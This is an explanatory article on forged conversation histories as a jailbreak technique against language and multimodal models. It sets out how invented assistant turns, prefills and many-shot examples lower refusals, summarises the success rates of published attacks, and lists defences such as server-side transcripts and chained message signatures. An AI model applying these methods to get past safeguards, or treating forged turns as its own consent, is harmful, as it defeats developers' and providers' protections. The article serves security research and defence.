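# Forged conversation histories as a jailbreak against multimodal language models

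## How a multimodal model reads a conversation, and what it means to forge one

A forged conversation history is a set of invented chat turns that someone gives to a language model as if they had taken place earlier in the conversation. It is a kind of jailbreak, which Microsoft (2024) defines as a technique that can cause a system's guardrails to fail. The guardrail here is mostly the model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests. The attacker writes replies in the model's name, in which it seems to have already cooperated, and then makes the request. Many other jailbreaks instead change the wording of the request itself. Researchers first demonstrated forged histories on text-only chatbots, and since 2025 they have also done so on multimodal models, which are large language models that take images (sometimes audio or video) as well as text.

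### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. The software turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the sequence so far. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the reply ends.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Contextual Attack*, describe multimodal models as a language backbone with a visual encoder added to handle images. In the common design, the encoder cuts the picture into small patches and computes vectors from them, and a further layer converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for text. The converted vectors join the sequence next to the words of the same message, and the language model processes both in the same way. Pictures use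 many tokens. In Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API*, a two-word greeting counts as 12 input tokens, and a picture with a one-line question counts as 1,030.

A chat model keeps nothing between requests. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that every turn is a fresh request in which the application supplies the conversation so far. When a user sends a third message, the application sends the first two messages, each followed by its reply, and then the third, and the model continues from there. Engineers call such a service stateless. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the company's text generation requests as stateless, and Anthropic's service is also stateless by default. *Architecting Conversational Data Systems for Stateless LLM APIs* (2026) says providers use this design because it lets them spread the load over many machines and keep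 their customers apart.

Both companies also offer to store the conversation themselves. With OpenAI, a developer can pass an identifier for the previous response in place of the old messages. Anthropic has a trial version of a similar feature, whose stored threads expire five minutes after the last request. The reply still depends on the whole transcript, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input. Servers do save some of their computations on earlier tokens, as Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, but this only spares them repeated work. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, call the history "infrastructure rather than a property of the model" and conclude that people can modify it like any other infrastructure.

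### Who is speaking

A model receives everything as one stream, so the input has to mark who wrote what. Applications keep a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role label. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running open models, lists the common labels: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for directives on how the model should act. Systems that browse or run programs add a label for tool output. A chat template then joins the list into a single sequence, with special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and its role.

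Different developers use different templates, and a model comes to depend on the one it was trained with. Meng and colleagues tried to switch Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to the template of Meta's Llama 3 by fine-tuning it on its own answers to 10,000 prompts, rewritten in the new format. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, fell from 41.2 to 28.8.

The labels also indicate how much authority each message has. OpenAI has its models put the company's platform rules first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's. An assistant label mostly doesn't mark an instruction. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes its intended meaning as "this is my own output, trust and continue", whereas a user label marks outside text that may be hostile and needs a response.

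The role label is also just tokens. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave, describes assistant messages as text sampled from the language model. It also notes that the application always sets the role and the model never does. In an honest conversation, the application uses the assistant role only for text the model produced, but the token sequence alone doesn't show whether it did.

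### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web and some of it harmful. After this stage, the model will continue a dangerous question with a dangerous answer if that is the likely continuation. It learns to refuse in the second stage, post-training, when developers train it on example conversations made by joining prompts and responses with the chat template.

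Meng and colleagues name the usual methods for training a model to decline harmful questions and still answer ordinary ones. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Direct preference optimization gets a similar effect directly from pairs of better and worse answers.

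Refusal is a learned tendency to give a high probability to words that decline when they follow certain sequences. Many services also run separate filters over inputs and outputs. Post-training typically scores only the final response in each example conversation. The earlier turns, including the assistant's, are taken as given, so this objective alone doesn't train the model to judge whether they took place.

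### The forged history defined

With a small change to the notation of Miao and colleagues, one can write an attack of this kind as

$$S = (P_1, R_1, P_2, R_2, \dots, P_N, R_N, Q)$$

Each $P_i$ is a message labeled as the user's, each $R_i$ is a reply labeled as the assistant's, and $Q$ is the final request. In a real conversation, the user writes the prompts and the model generates each reply from what precedes it. In a forged history, the attacker writes both the prompts and the replies, then submits the whole sequence at once. The target model generates nothing until its answer to $Q$. Prompts can contain images, and so can replies where the interface allows it. An attacker can also add invented turns to a partly real conversation.

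Someone can supply such a history without breaking into anything. OpenAI teaches developers the format with a knock-knock joke in which the developer has written the assistant's "Who's there?" by hand. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages don't have to come from its model, Claude. This lets developers restore a saved chat or show the model what tone to take. By the definition above, the knock-knock joke is a harmless forged history, but problems arise when someone the developer meant to restrain writes the history. A study of website chatbot plugins, cited by Giovanny and colleagues, found that eight of seventeen sent histories without any integrity check.

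The basic claim behind the attack is that the reply depends on the history as well as on the request. Meng and colleagues put it as an inequality. Writing $\pi$ for the model's probability distribution, $Y$ for the reply, and $H$ and $H'$ for two different histories, it comes to

$$\pi(Y \mid H, Q) \neq \pi(Y \mid H', Q)$$

This dependence on the history is nearly trivial, since a chatbot needs the history to follow a request like "make it shorter". An attacker needs a history $H'$ that makes the total probability of replies refusing $Q$ much lower than it was after $H$.

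It helps to see where the history enters. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, each conditioned on everything before it:

$$\pi(Y \mid H, Q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid H, Q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

*Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same product, with the image as an added condition. Every factor depends on $H$, including the first few, where the reply starts either to decline or to comply. Those few may matter most because, according to Meng and colleagues, safety training often constrains only the first tokens of an answer. If that is right, a forged history that gets the reply to start complying has little safety training left to overcome. In either case, the history only changes the probabilities, so the same one can fail on one try and succeed on the next.

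### A discount code

Suppose a shop runs a chat assistant on its website. The system message includes the current discount code, so that the model can recognise it when a customer types it in, and an instruction never to give the code out.

A customer sends a photo of a receipt and asks whether the purchase earns a discount. The assistant reads the date and total off the receipt and explains that it can't hand out discount codes. The customer asks for a code anyway. A decently trained model should decline again, because the shop is the developer and its rule outranks the customer's wish, and because the assistant has already said no.

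The customer could instead rewrite the assistant's reply and leave the system message, the photo, the first question and the final request unchanged. In the new version, the assistant reads off the same date and total, confirms that the purchase qualifies, and promises the code. After that promise, giving the code continues the conversation naturally, while refusing would contradict the assistant's previous turn.

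The shop's rule is still there at the top, and the model may well follow it. Nothing guarantees that so small a forgery works. But if the shop tested its assistant only on honest conversations, its results say little about how often the assistant will refuse in this one. The photo makes a modest contribution. The receipt is real and the invented reply describes it correctly, so the false turn agrees with something else in the sequence, though a receipt is no evidence that anyone promised anything. (Miao and colleagues give the picture a much larger part in their attack, called VisCo.)

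Wei and colleagues ran an even simpler and equally harmless test on ChatGPT. They placed a made-up exchange inside an ordinary user message, with a meaningless string of letters as the assistant's turn. ChatGPT then identified the string as its own last response. This is evidence that a model can mistake an invented turn for a real one, but it doesn't show whether that mistake can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

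### Three relatives

A genuine multi-turn attack produces a sequence of the same form, but the target model wrote every $R$. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these attacks, describes a loop in which the attacker picks a query based on the conversation so far, the target replies, the pair joins the history, and a judge scores the result, until the attack succeeds or the turns run out. The attacker can influence the target's replies but can't dictate them. The attack in *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) leads up to the harmful question through milder ones, and it fails if the target flags any of them as dangerous. A forger avoids this problem by inventing replies that contain no refusals. However, a service can't stop a genuine multi-turn attack by checking whether the earlier turns took place, because they did.

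Many-shot jailbreaking is a closer relative. Anil and colleagues (2024) filled the prompt with a long list of dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model carried the pattern over to a new question. The method relies on in-context learning, the ability of large models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), which tested the method among others, used 50, 100 and 200 examples. Anil and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood of the jailbroken reply, which is high when the model gives that reply little probability, follows a power law, so each doubling of the list shrinks it by about the same factor. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicates this result on a small Llama 3.1 model.

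Strictly speaking, a many-shot list whose examples sit under role labels is a forged history with a very large $N$. But many-shot examples can be unrelated to one another, and the attack works because there are so many of them. A forged history in the narrower sense is usually a few turns long, and its turns form a single conversation leading to the final request.

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's next reply, $R_{N+1}$, after the final request, and the model continues from there. Prefilling, too, has legitimate uses; Anthropic's example gets a model to answer a multiple-choice question with only the letter. It is also a potent attack on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found every recent model in its evaluation vulnerable. A provider can disable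 prefilling and still accept forged histories, and Anthropic does roughly this. Among its Claude models, only version 4.5 and earlier accept a request that ends in a half-written reply. Newer ones return an error, but developers can still write the earlier assistant messages themselves.

### From in-context examples to images

The idea took about two years to reach multimodal models. In October 2023, *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* proposed putting a handful of example exchanges in the prompt to make a model less safe, or safer. In 2024, Anil and colleagues used hundreds of examples, while Wei and colleagues planted turns in the conversation itself. In March 2025, Meng and colleagues published the Dialogue Injection Attack, which invents a dialogue to suit the request. The same month, Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than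 you think* (2025) presented the Context Compliance Attack, which needs only one invented assistant reply that ends in an offer and a user message that accepts it. Microsoft traced the weakness to services that let the client supply the history. The first multimodal versions came in July 2025. Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, forged messages from a Gemini model that generates images, and proposed presenting fabricated pictures as the model's earlier work. Miao and colleagues built their invented dialogues around a picture that the model needs in order to understand the final request.

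## Who can write the history, and how a service can check it

The customer in the discount-code example could rewrite the assistant's reply only if the shop's software let customers write assistant turns. That depends mostly on who stores the transcript between turns.

It also matters whose rules the attacker wants to get around. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection by the parties involved. A jailbreak involves the company that provides the model and a user who wants to get past that company's safeguards. Prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into an application's input, also involves the developer who built the application and gave it its own rules. A forged history can be used for either attack. A shop that authenticates its transcripts protects itself from visitors who might forge them, but the shop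 could still send a forged history to the model's provider.

In both cases, the attacker does not need the model's weights or training data. They only need to send requests and present some of their own text to the model as the assistant's.

### Who holds the transcript

Providers' services are stateless by default, so a developer who calls a model through an API (the interface programs use to send requests) usually holds the transcript. Anthropic's main interface accepts up to 100,000 messages in one request, according to its reference page, *Create a Message*. Meng and colleagues call forging a history through an API straightforward, because the client can set the earlier replies directly. The client can also write the system message. Someone who runs an open-weight model has even more freedom, since they assemble the whole token sequence on their own machine.

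A provider can store the transcript instead. OpenAI keeps each response for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. Its conversation objects have no such time limit and can carry a chat between devices. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*, developers on the older Chat Completions interface still have to manage the history themselves. Anthropic opened a trial of a similar feature, message threads, on November 2, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. The server lets a client continue each response only once.

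A client can't change old turns in the provider's storage, but it may have written those turns itself. Anthropic deletes a thread within an hour of its last use. If a client then tries to continue the thread, the API returns an error with instructions to resend the full conversation and start a new thread. The server may no longer have an original to compare with the resent copy. Provider storage therefore saves bandwidth and prevents accidents, but a developer can still forge a history.

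A chat site can also keep the transcript on its own server and accept only new messages from users. Wei and colleagues' test on ChatGPT showed that even then, a model can treat text inside a single message as separate turns.

Some websites do neither. They leave the transcript in the visitor's browser and trust whatever comes back.

### Chatbots that trust the browser

Small businesses often add a chatbot to their site with a plugin, ready-made software that passes messages between the visitor and a commercial model. Kaya and colleagues studied 17 of these plugins, seven made for WordPress and ten that work on any site. They searched the page code in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found traces of the plugins on 10,417 sites in the August 2024 archive and 17,474 in the April 2025 archive. They then installed each plugin on their own test site, connected it to an OpenAI model,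 and read the network traffic.

Three plugins hold the conversation in a connection that stays open for the length of the chat. The other 14 use ordinary web requests, which don't retain earlier messages, so the conversation must be stored separately. Six store it on a server or with the model's provider. The remaining eight, the unchecked ones mentioned earlier, have the visitor's browser send some or all of the history with each new message. Seven of these eight accepted both invented system messages and invented assistant messages, and one accepted only invented assistant messages.

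About 8,000 of the sites in the 2024 archive used one of these eight plugins, and half of those used the most popular one. That figure counts all sites with a plugin's code on their pages, including some whose chatbots didn't work. When the researchers visited 200 random sites from the full list, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

A site owner would have had trouble noticing a forgery. The plugins' dashboards showed the chatbot's usual greeting even when an attacker had replaced it, and they left out system messages. With three of the eight plugins, the owner could have found the forged messages in the model provider's logs.

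The researchers also used the flaw on 300 live sites that ran the most popular plugin, to see whether the chatbots would reveal their system prompts. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites. A forged message worked on 56% under the system label and 55% under the assistant label. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the forgery, because the forged message included a persuasive instruction that the plain request lacked. The researchers didn't have the real prompts, so they counted an answer as a leak if it read like a system prompt.

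Kaya and colleagues avoided both problems with a controlled experiment. They built a simulated sales chatbot for a water-bottle company and gave it the same instruction under different role labels. They tried three tasks on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: revealing the system prompt, writing computer code, and using a notification tool to send the company's staff a link chosen by the attacker. They ran each combination ten times. The table shows the average number of successes out of ten when the system prompt told the model to stick to its job.

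| Task | Instruction in the user's message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 0 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Write code | 0 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Misuse the notification tool | 3.8 | 6.7 | 4.0 |

The label makes a large difference in the first two rows, where the same words achieved nothing in the user's own message. But the averages describe few individual models, because most complied either nearly every time or almost never. Under this system prompt, GPT-4o wrote the code in all ten runs with a forged assistant message and in two with a forged system message. GPT-4.1 mini wrote it in none of the runs with a forged assistant message and in all ten with a forged system message. Claude Sonnet 4 never revealed its prompt or wrote code under any label, but it misused the notification tool in every run with a forged assistant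 message and in none with a user message. The Gemini models misused the tool in every run under either of those labels, so forging a message gave the attacker no advantage there.

Kaya and colleagues attribute the gap to how developers train models to rank instructions. In the training examples, users try to override the system message and fail. The model learns from these examples to distrust users, on the assumption that the labels are accurate. A forged label changes who seems to be speaking, so the input falls outside what the training covered.

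These results are more relevant to the authority of a false label than to invented conversations. The forged message was an instruction rather than a record of earlier cooperation. The tasks involved breaking a shop's rules, not a provider's safety rules, and the experiment used no images.

In October 2024, the researchers told the makers of all eight plugins about the flaw. Four replied within three days. By December, the most popular plugin had moved its message handling to the server, and its maker gave customers stricter default system prompts. The maker of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the problem but said that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". That plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts the message. The other six makers had not fixed the flaw by the time of the study. The study's figures for the seven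 plugins that still had the flaw add up to roughly 5,700 sites in April 2025.

### Keeping or signing the history

The most popular plugin adopted the simplest fix, which is to keep the conversation history on the server. When a visitor opens a chat, the server creates a conversation identifier and ties it to that visitor's session. The browser then sends only the identifier and the new message. The server looks up the stored turns, adds the new message under the user label, calls the model, stores the reply, and sends a copy back for display. It ignores any old turns or role labels the browser sends, so a visitor who edits the assistant's reply on their screen changes only what they see.

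A developer who doesn't want to store conversations can sign them. Kaya and colleagues suggest that the server sign its messages with a secret key held only on the server. If the server signs each message separately, an attacker could still drop a refusal, or take a genuine "Yes, of course" from a chat about opening hours and place it after a request for a discount code.

One way to prevent this is to make each signature depend on everything before it. Let $k$ be the server's secret key, $c$ the conversation's identifier, and $P_i$ and $R_i$ the prompt and reply of turn $i$, as before. After each turn the server computes a tag

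$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}_k(c, t_{i-1}, P_i, R_i)$$

where MAC stands for message authentication code, a short string that nobody can feasibly compute without the key, and $t_0$ is a fixed starting value. The browser keeps the transcript and the latest tag. On the next request, the server recomputes the chain from the beginning and rejects the history if the final tag doesn't match. Changing one word of $R_1$ changes $t_1$ and, through it, every later tag.

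A chain like this still lets a visitor return to an earlier turn. The tag from turn three stays valid after turn four, so someone who got a refusal can go back and try again. Many chat products offer this as a feature, with a button to edit a message or regenerate a reply. To prevent this, a server has to store the latest tag for each conversation, and then it might as well store more of the transcript.

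For a multimodal model, the tag has to cover the image itself. If the history contains only a web address, someone can later put a different image at that address and change the conversation without editing the text.

Neither method catches a message that imitates several turns, because the visitor really did send it. To handle this, the service has to neutralise role markers in the user's text. The real markers are special tokens, so the software can encode each message as ordinary text and let only the chat template add special tokens. Anything in the message that resembles a marker then reaches the model as plain characters. The model may still read the text as a dialogue, but the software won't have added a false turn boundary. Some plugins in the study already escape or remove special characters.

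### What the providers check

All of this assumes the developer is honest but the visitor may not be. If the developer is the attacker, only the provider can check anything, and providers check little.

The clearest restriction is on prefilling, which Anthropic's newer models reject. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended the technique to get an answer in a set format or keep Claude in character during role-play. Anthropic's *Errors* now points developers to structured outputs instead.

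Anthropic will accept a half-written reply on a model that normally rejects them if it can tie the text to something one of its models just produced. When a Claude model refuses partway through a reply, the service may issue a token that lets the developer send the unfinished text to another model to complete. The token authorises that one prefill and works for five minutes, only for the same organisation and only with the same request.

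It has no such rule for the ordinary text of earlier replies. The nearest thing is a check on thinking blocks, encrypted records of the reasoning that Claude may produce before it answers. The client receives these blocks with each reply and sends them back on the next turn. In 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described signatures that reveal whether someone has altered a block. The newer check, which Anthropic's *preserved thinking* documents, also ties each block to what came before it, including the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message. If any of these has changed, the service returns an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the affected blocks and answers without them. It compares images by their bytes and ignores their addresses.

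The check began with Claude Fable 5.1 in accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026. Since November 9, it has applied to every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

This check partly authenticates the history of a conversation that contains thinking blocks. If a history contains none, the service has nothing to check, and an attacker who invents a conversation has no reason to include any. Anthropic tells developers who run into the error that they can remove the blocks, keep the text of each turn, and try again. The gap exists because Anthropic designed the check to protect Claude's hidden reasoning, not to establish that Claude wrote the visible replies. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help-centre article, says that people were editing earlier turns to make Claude print that reasoning, which they then used to train other models.

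OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning by default, and asks developers who manage their own history to send that reasoning back with the rest of the output. Its guide to conversation state doesn't describe any check that an assistant message in a developer-managed history matches something the model produced.

When Kaya and colleagues ran their tests, Anthropic and Google models accepted only one system message, at the top of a conversation, so a forged second one usually caused an error. Claude Fable 5.1, however, accepts system messages partway through a conversation and gives them the authority of the system prompt. With such a model, a plugin that passes on whatever role labels the browser sends would probably lose that accidental protection.

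### Why histories stay editable

It would be simpler to accept only assistant turns that the provider can verify. Too many honest applications would break.

Developers write assistant turns by hand to show a model what good answers look like. A language-teaching app might begin each chat with two invented exchanges in which the assistant gently corrects a sentence, then asks a follow-up question.

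Long chats are another reason. A conversation can grow longer than a model can read at once, and every turn costs more than the last. Many applications therefore replace the oldest turns with a summary, which Anthropic thinks is the most common reason its new check causes trouble. Providers have started to shorten conversations themselves. OpenAI's *Compact a response* describes a request that returns a shortened conversation, and Anthropic signs the summaries that its own service writes so that it can reject altered ones. But Anthropic also recommends a version in which the developer's software writes the summary and sends it as a user message without any of the old turns, and a signature can't show whether that summary matches the original conversation.

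Some conversations move between models. An application may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, or switch when a model is unavailable. A company can manage this among its own models. Anthropic keeps the reasoning from its other models when a chat moves to Fable 5.2, and drops Fable 5.2's reasoning when the chat moves the other way. A chat that began with another company's model is harder to check, because the new provider has no key to verify the earlier replies. It can either trust the developer's copy of them or refuse the customer.

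Providers could limit the damage without banning invented turns. They might let developers mark these turns as examples, or give the model a different label for replies that nobody has verified. An attacker could still mark turns falsely if the provider relied on the developer's word, so unsigned turns would have to get the less trusted label by default. It is unclear whether models would learn how much to distrust turns with that label.

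### What an authentic history doesn't prevent

Even if the shop stores the transcript, ignores old turns from the browser, and encodes messages safely, a customer can paste an invented conversation into the chat box as plain text and ask the assistant to continue it. The stored history is still authentic, because the customer did send that message. These precautions ensure that the invented conversation reaches the model as user-written text, but how much this weakens the attack depends on how models treat such text.

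Authentication also doesn't show whether the model produced the text that the server stored. In the plugin study, 15 of the 17 plugins could gather material from a website's pages for the chatbot to use, including text written by strangers. Of the 100 online shops that the researchers examined, 13 had chatbots that gave details from customer reviews. Four plugins appeared to pass such material to the model under the assistant label, and seven under the system label. If one of these plugins signed its history, the signature would also cover a hostile review, because the server put it there. It is better to give outside material the tool label, which models are trained to trust least.

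A customer can still attack the model through a real multi-turn conversation. This passes every check described here because the model wrote each reply itself, and a cooperative reply obtained this way influences the next answer just as a forged one would.

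## How the content of earlier turns pulls the next answer along

A cooperative reply makes a cooperative next answer more likely whether the reply is forged or genuine, so the effect must come from what the earlier turns contain or from how the model reads their labels. The influence of the contents is called contextual priming. *Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2025) took the term from psychology, where an early stimulus biases a later judgment. One of the paper's examples is a field study in which shoppers were more likely to choose French wine when the shop played accordion music. There are at least three explanations of what causes contextual priming in a language model.

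### What might cause the pull

One explanation is that models keep their answers coherent with earlier turns, because they learn from text in which people mostly carry on the way they started. In a recipe, for example, the method follows the ingredients. Meng and colleagues point out that real text rarely shows someone agreeing to a request and then declining it. In *CHASE*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to conversations, where a model that appears to have answered one harmful request would contradict itself by refusing a similar one. If coherence is the cause, a forged history should work best when the final request follows naturally from it. A single closely related exchange could then be enough, while an unrelated one should have little effect.

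The pull could also be a case of in-context learning, with the earlier turns serving as examples of how this assistant behaves. A simple model of this treats the history as evidence about which kind of assistant is speaking, a permissive one or a cautious one:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{permissive} \mid H)}{\Pr(\text{cautious} \mid H)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{permissive})}{\Pr(\text{cautious})} \times \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Pr(R_i \mid P_i, \text{permissive})}{\Pr(R_i \mid P_i, \text{cautious})}$$

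Here we assume, for simplicity, that each reply $R_i$ depends only on its own prompt $P_i$. Every reply that a permissive assistant would be more likely to write than a cautious one slightly raises the odds that the assistant is permissive. This fits the finding that many-shot jailbreaking works better with more examples. It also implies that a flagrantly harmful reply should be the strongest evidence, because a cautious assistant would almost never write one.

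The shallow-refusal explanation assumes that safety training mostly constrains the first few tokens of a reply, a claim Meng and colleagues take from earlier work by Qi and others. This explains prefilling directly, but it applies less obviously to a forged history. The invented agreement is in an earlier turn, so the model still has to begin a new reply with the tokens that training has changed most. The explanation applies only if the model treats its new reply as a continuation of the forged one. If models did this readily, a forged reply could be as short as a phrase of agreement.

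These explanations overlap, and more than one could be true. But they differ on whether a phrase of agreement is enough to influence the next answer, whether the number of examples matters, and whether a more blatant history has a stronger effect.

### One forged exchange

Miao led the work on both VisCo, which uses images, and Response Attack, which uses only text. Response Attack consists of one forged exchange and a final request, so $N = 1$ in the earlier notation. An auxiliary open model, modified so that it no longer refuses, rewords the harmful request in milder terms, then writes a reply and a follow-up question, which becomes the final request. The target model sees everything at once and answers only the follow-up.

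The attack comes in two versions. In one, the forged reply is a complete answer and the follow-up asks for something beyond it. A harmless equivalent would open with a question about growing tomatoes on a balcony, followed by a forged reply explaining how to grow them in pots and a request for a method that takes up less space. In the other version, the forged reply is only an outline (choose a variety, prepare the soil, water, harvest) and the follow-up asks for the details. The outline version is probably more worrying, because the target model has to supply the details itself.

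Miao and colleagues tried both on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The eight targets were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sizes of Llama 3, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama. These models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are no longer at the frontier. GPT-4o also judged the answers, scoring each from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table gives the average over the eight models, with one attempt per request.

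| What the model received | Average success |
|---|---|
| Reworded request, full reply, follow-up | 78.8% |
| Reworded request, outline, follow-up | 73.3% |
| Full reply and follow-up, opening request left out | 75.6% |
| The same, with a reply and follow-up written from the original request | 60.6% |
| Original request, full reply, follow-up | 57.2% |
| Original request, outline, follow-up | 29.9% |
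| Reworded request alone | 48.5% |
| Reworded request, phrase of agreement, follow-up | 40.5% |

An outline worked nearly as well as a full answer, as the coherence hypothesis predicts, because filling in an outline is a natural way to continue from it. Removing the opening request made little difference, evidently because the model can infer the topic from the assistant's reply that then starts the history.

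The run that produced the 48.5% figure removes both the injected reply and the follow-up question, although Miao and colleagues present it as the attack without the reply. The difference of about 30 points from the full attack therefore reflects the reply and the follow-up together. In the reduced run, the model answers the reworded request in an otherwise empty conversation, while in the full attack it answers the follow-up. A follow-up that asks whether there is another way to do something contains less to object to than the request it came from, and it might draw more compliance for that reason alone. To isolate the reply's effect, one would keep both user messages and put a harmless reply of similar length between them.

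Miao and colleagues also argue that the injected context is the main reason the attack works, because the original request with a full forged reply succeeded more often on average (57.2%) than the reworded request with no history (48.5%). The opposite was true for both OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 gave a harmful answer to 51.0% of the reworded requests with no history, but to only 20.0% when the history contained the original wording and a full reply. For GPT-4o the figures were 40.5% and 38.5%. When an outline replaced the full reply, the original request succeeded only 29.9% of the time on average. On some models, then, much of the apparent effect of the history comes from the milder wording of the request.

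### Is apparent consent enough?

The run with a phrase of agreement comes closer to a fair test of the reply's content. The history still has an opening request, a reply and a follow-up, but the reply is now a single confident phrase that promises the answer without giving it. Success fell from 78.8% to 40.5%, which is lower than for the reworded request with no history. This suggests that the model wasn't responding mainly to apparent consent.

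Two models account for most of the difference in that last comparison. The DeepSeek model dropped from 55.5% with no history to 29.0% with the phrase of agreement, and QwQ-32B dropped from 68.0% to 46.5%. Both are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The other six models averaged about 44% with no history and 41% with the phrase, so it mostly made no difference. This doesn't fit well with the view that a model will go on to comply once it seems to have agreed, and it suggests that these models didn't treat the new reply as a continuation of the old opening.

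Miao and colleagues don't say, however, whether they wrote a new follow-up for this run. If they reused the old one, the assistant in the tomato example would promise to explain how to grow tomatoes on a balcony and then stop, and the user would ask for a method that takes less space than the one just described, though none was. A model could answer such a muddled question cooperatively and still score below 5. The result shows that a bare promise isn't enough in this design, but a promise followed by a better-fitting final message might do more.

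In the Context Compliance Attack, a forged reply ends in an offer and the user accepts it, so the final message fits the reply closely. Microsoft reports that the attack got past the safeguards of a diverse set of open and proprietary models without any optimization. The offer expresses consent and specifies what comes next, so a one-word acceptance is a complete request. The two findings are compatible if success depends on how well the final message follows from the reply, which again points to coherence.

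The first of Meng and colleagues' two Dialogue Injection attacks forges the opening of a cooperative answer and then has the user ask for the rest. They found that its success depends heavily on the model. They tested it on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, with Meta's safety classifier LlamaGuard-2 as the judge model. With one query per request, the attack succeeded 90.6% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, 57.1% on Llama-3-8B, 13.3% on GPT-4o and never on Llama-3.1-8B. All four models date from 2024, and the two Llamas came out only months apart. Meng and colleagues suspect that developers patched the weakness in between.

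Even the successful attacks relied on more than forged agreement. The history also contained a replacement system message, invented exchanges in which the assistant says it doesn't intend to refuse, and a complaint that the assistant's last answer fell short. When Meng and colleagues removed only the replacement system message, the success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 57.1% to 1.0%. On Gemma-2-9B, the success rate stayed at or above 79.8% when they removed any one of these parts.

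### Getting past the opening words

The best evidence for shallow refusal in this literature comes from a measurement rather than an attack. Meng and colleagues wrote the opening words of a complying answer to each harmful request in AdvBench, then computed the probability two Llama models assigned to those words, once directly after the request and once after a harmless 100-word paragraph. The paragraph made the compliant opening more likely, even though the opening didn't follow naturally from it. Coherence gives no reason to expect this increase, but shallow refusal does, because the paragraph moves the critical words away from the start of the reply, where safety training has most of its effect.

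The paragraphs were about the keywords of each request, though, so repeated vocabulary might explain part of the increase. Testing paragraphs on unrelated subjects would have shown how much. A more probable opening also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer will be harmful.

Dialogue Injection's second attack uses this finding by giving the model a preliminary task to complete before it answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, where forged agreement had failed completely, it succeeded on 65.4% of requests with one query each. On GPT-4o it reached 52.8%. The delay can't be credited with all of this success, because the task also keeps the harmful wording out of the input. With ten queries per request and a new wording after each failure, Dialogue Injection reached 82% on GPT-4o and 89% on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper leads with these figures, which measure a persistent attacker's success against models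 from 2024.

This attack also forges an answer in the history, a poor attempt at the preliminary task, and the user then asks the assistant to improve it. Without that exchange, one-query success fell from 46.7% to 11.3% on Llama-2-7B and from 28.7% to 10.2% on Gemma-2-9B, though only from 60.2% to 55.4% on Llama-3-8B. Correcting a bad draft is a natural next step for an assistant, so even an attack designed around shallow refusal seems to rely substantially on coherence.

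### More examples, or a better one?

In tests by Miao and colleagues, a single forged exchange worked far more often than many examples, although in-context learning predicts that more examples should have a stronger effect. Their Response Attack, which used one forged exchange and up to three attempts per request, had an average success rate of 94.8% when the forged reply was complete and 89.1% when it was an outline. Many-shot jailbreaking, one of their baselines, averaged 6.7%. It used 128 examples for most models and 16 for the two Llama 3 models, which can't read as much text at once. It never succeeded on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama-3-8B, and did best on the DeepSeek model, at 23.5%.

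On these models, a single forged reply tailored to the request could outdo 128 loosely related ones, so the number of lessons was not decisive. But the two attacks also differ in other ways. Response Attack rewords its requests, which helps a lot by itself. Many-shot jailbreaking had also been public for about a year when Miao and colleagues ran their tests, so developers may have trained some of these models to resist it. One could still call the single forged reply a lesson, but it would rely on relevance, whereas many-shot jailbreaking relies on repetition.

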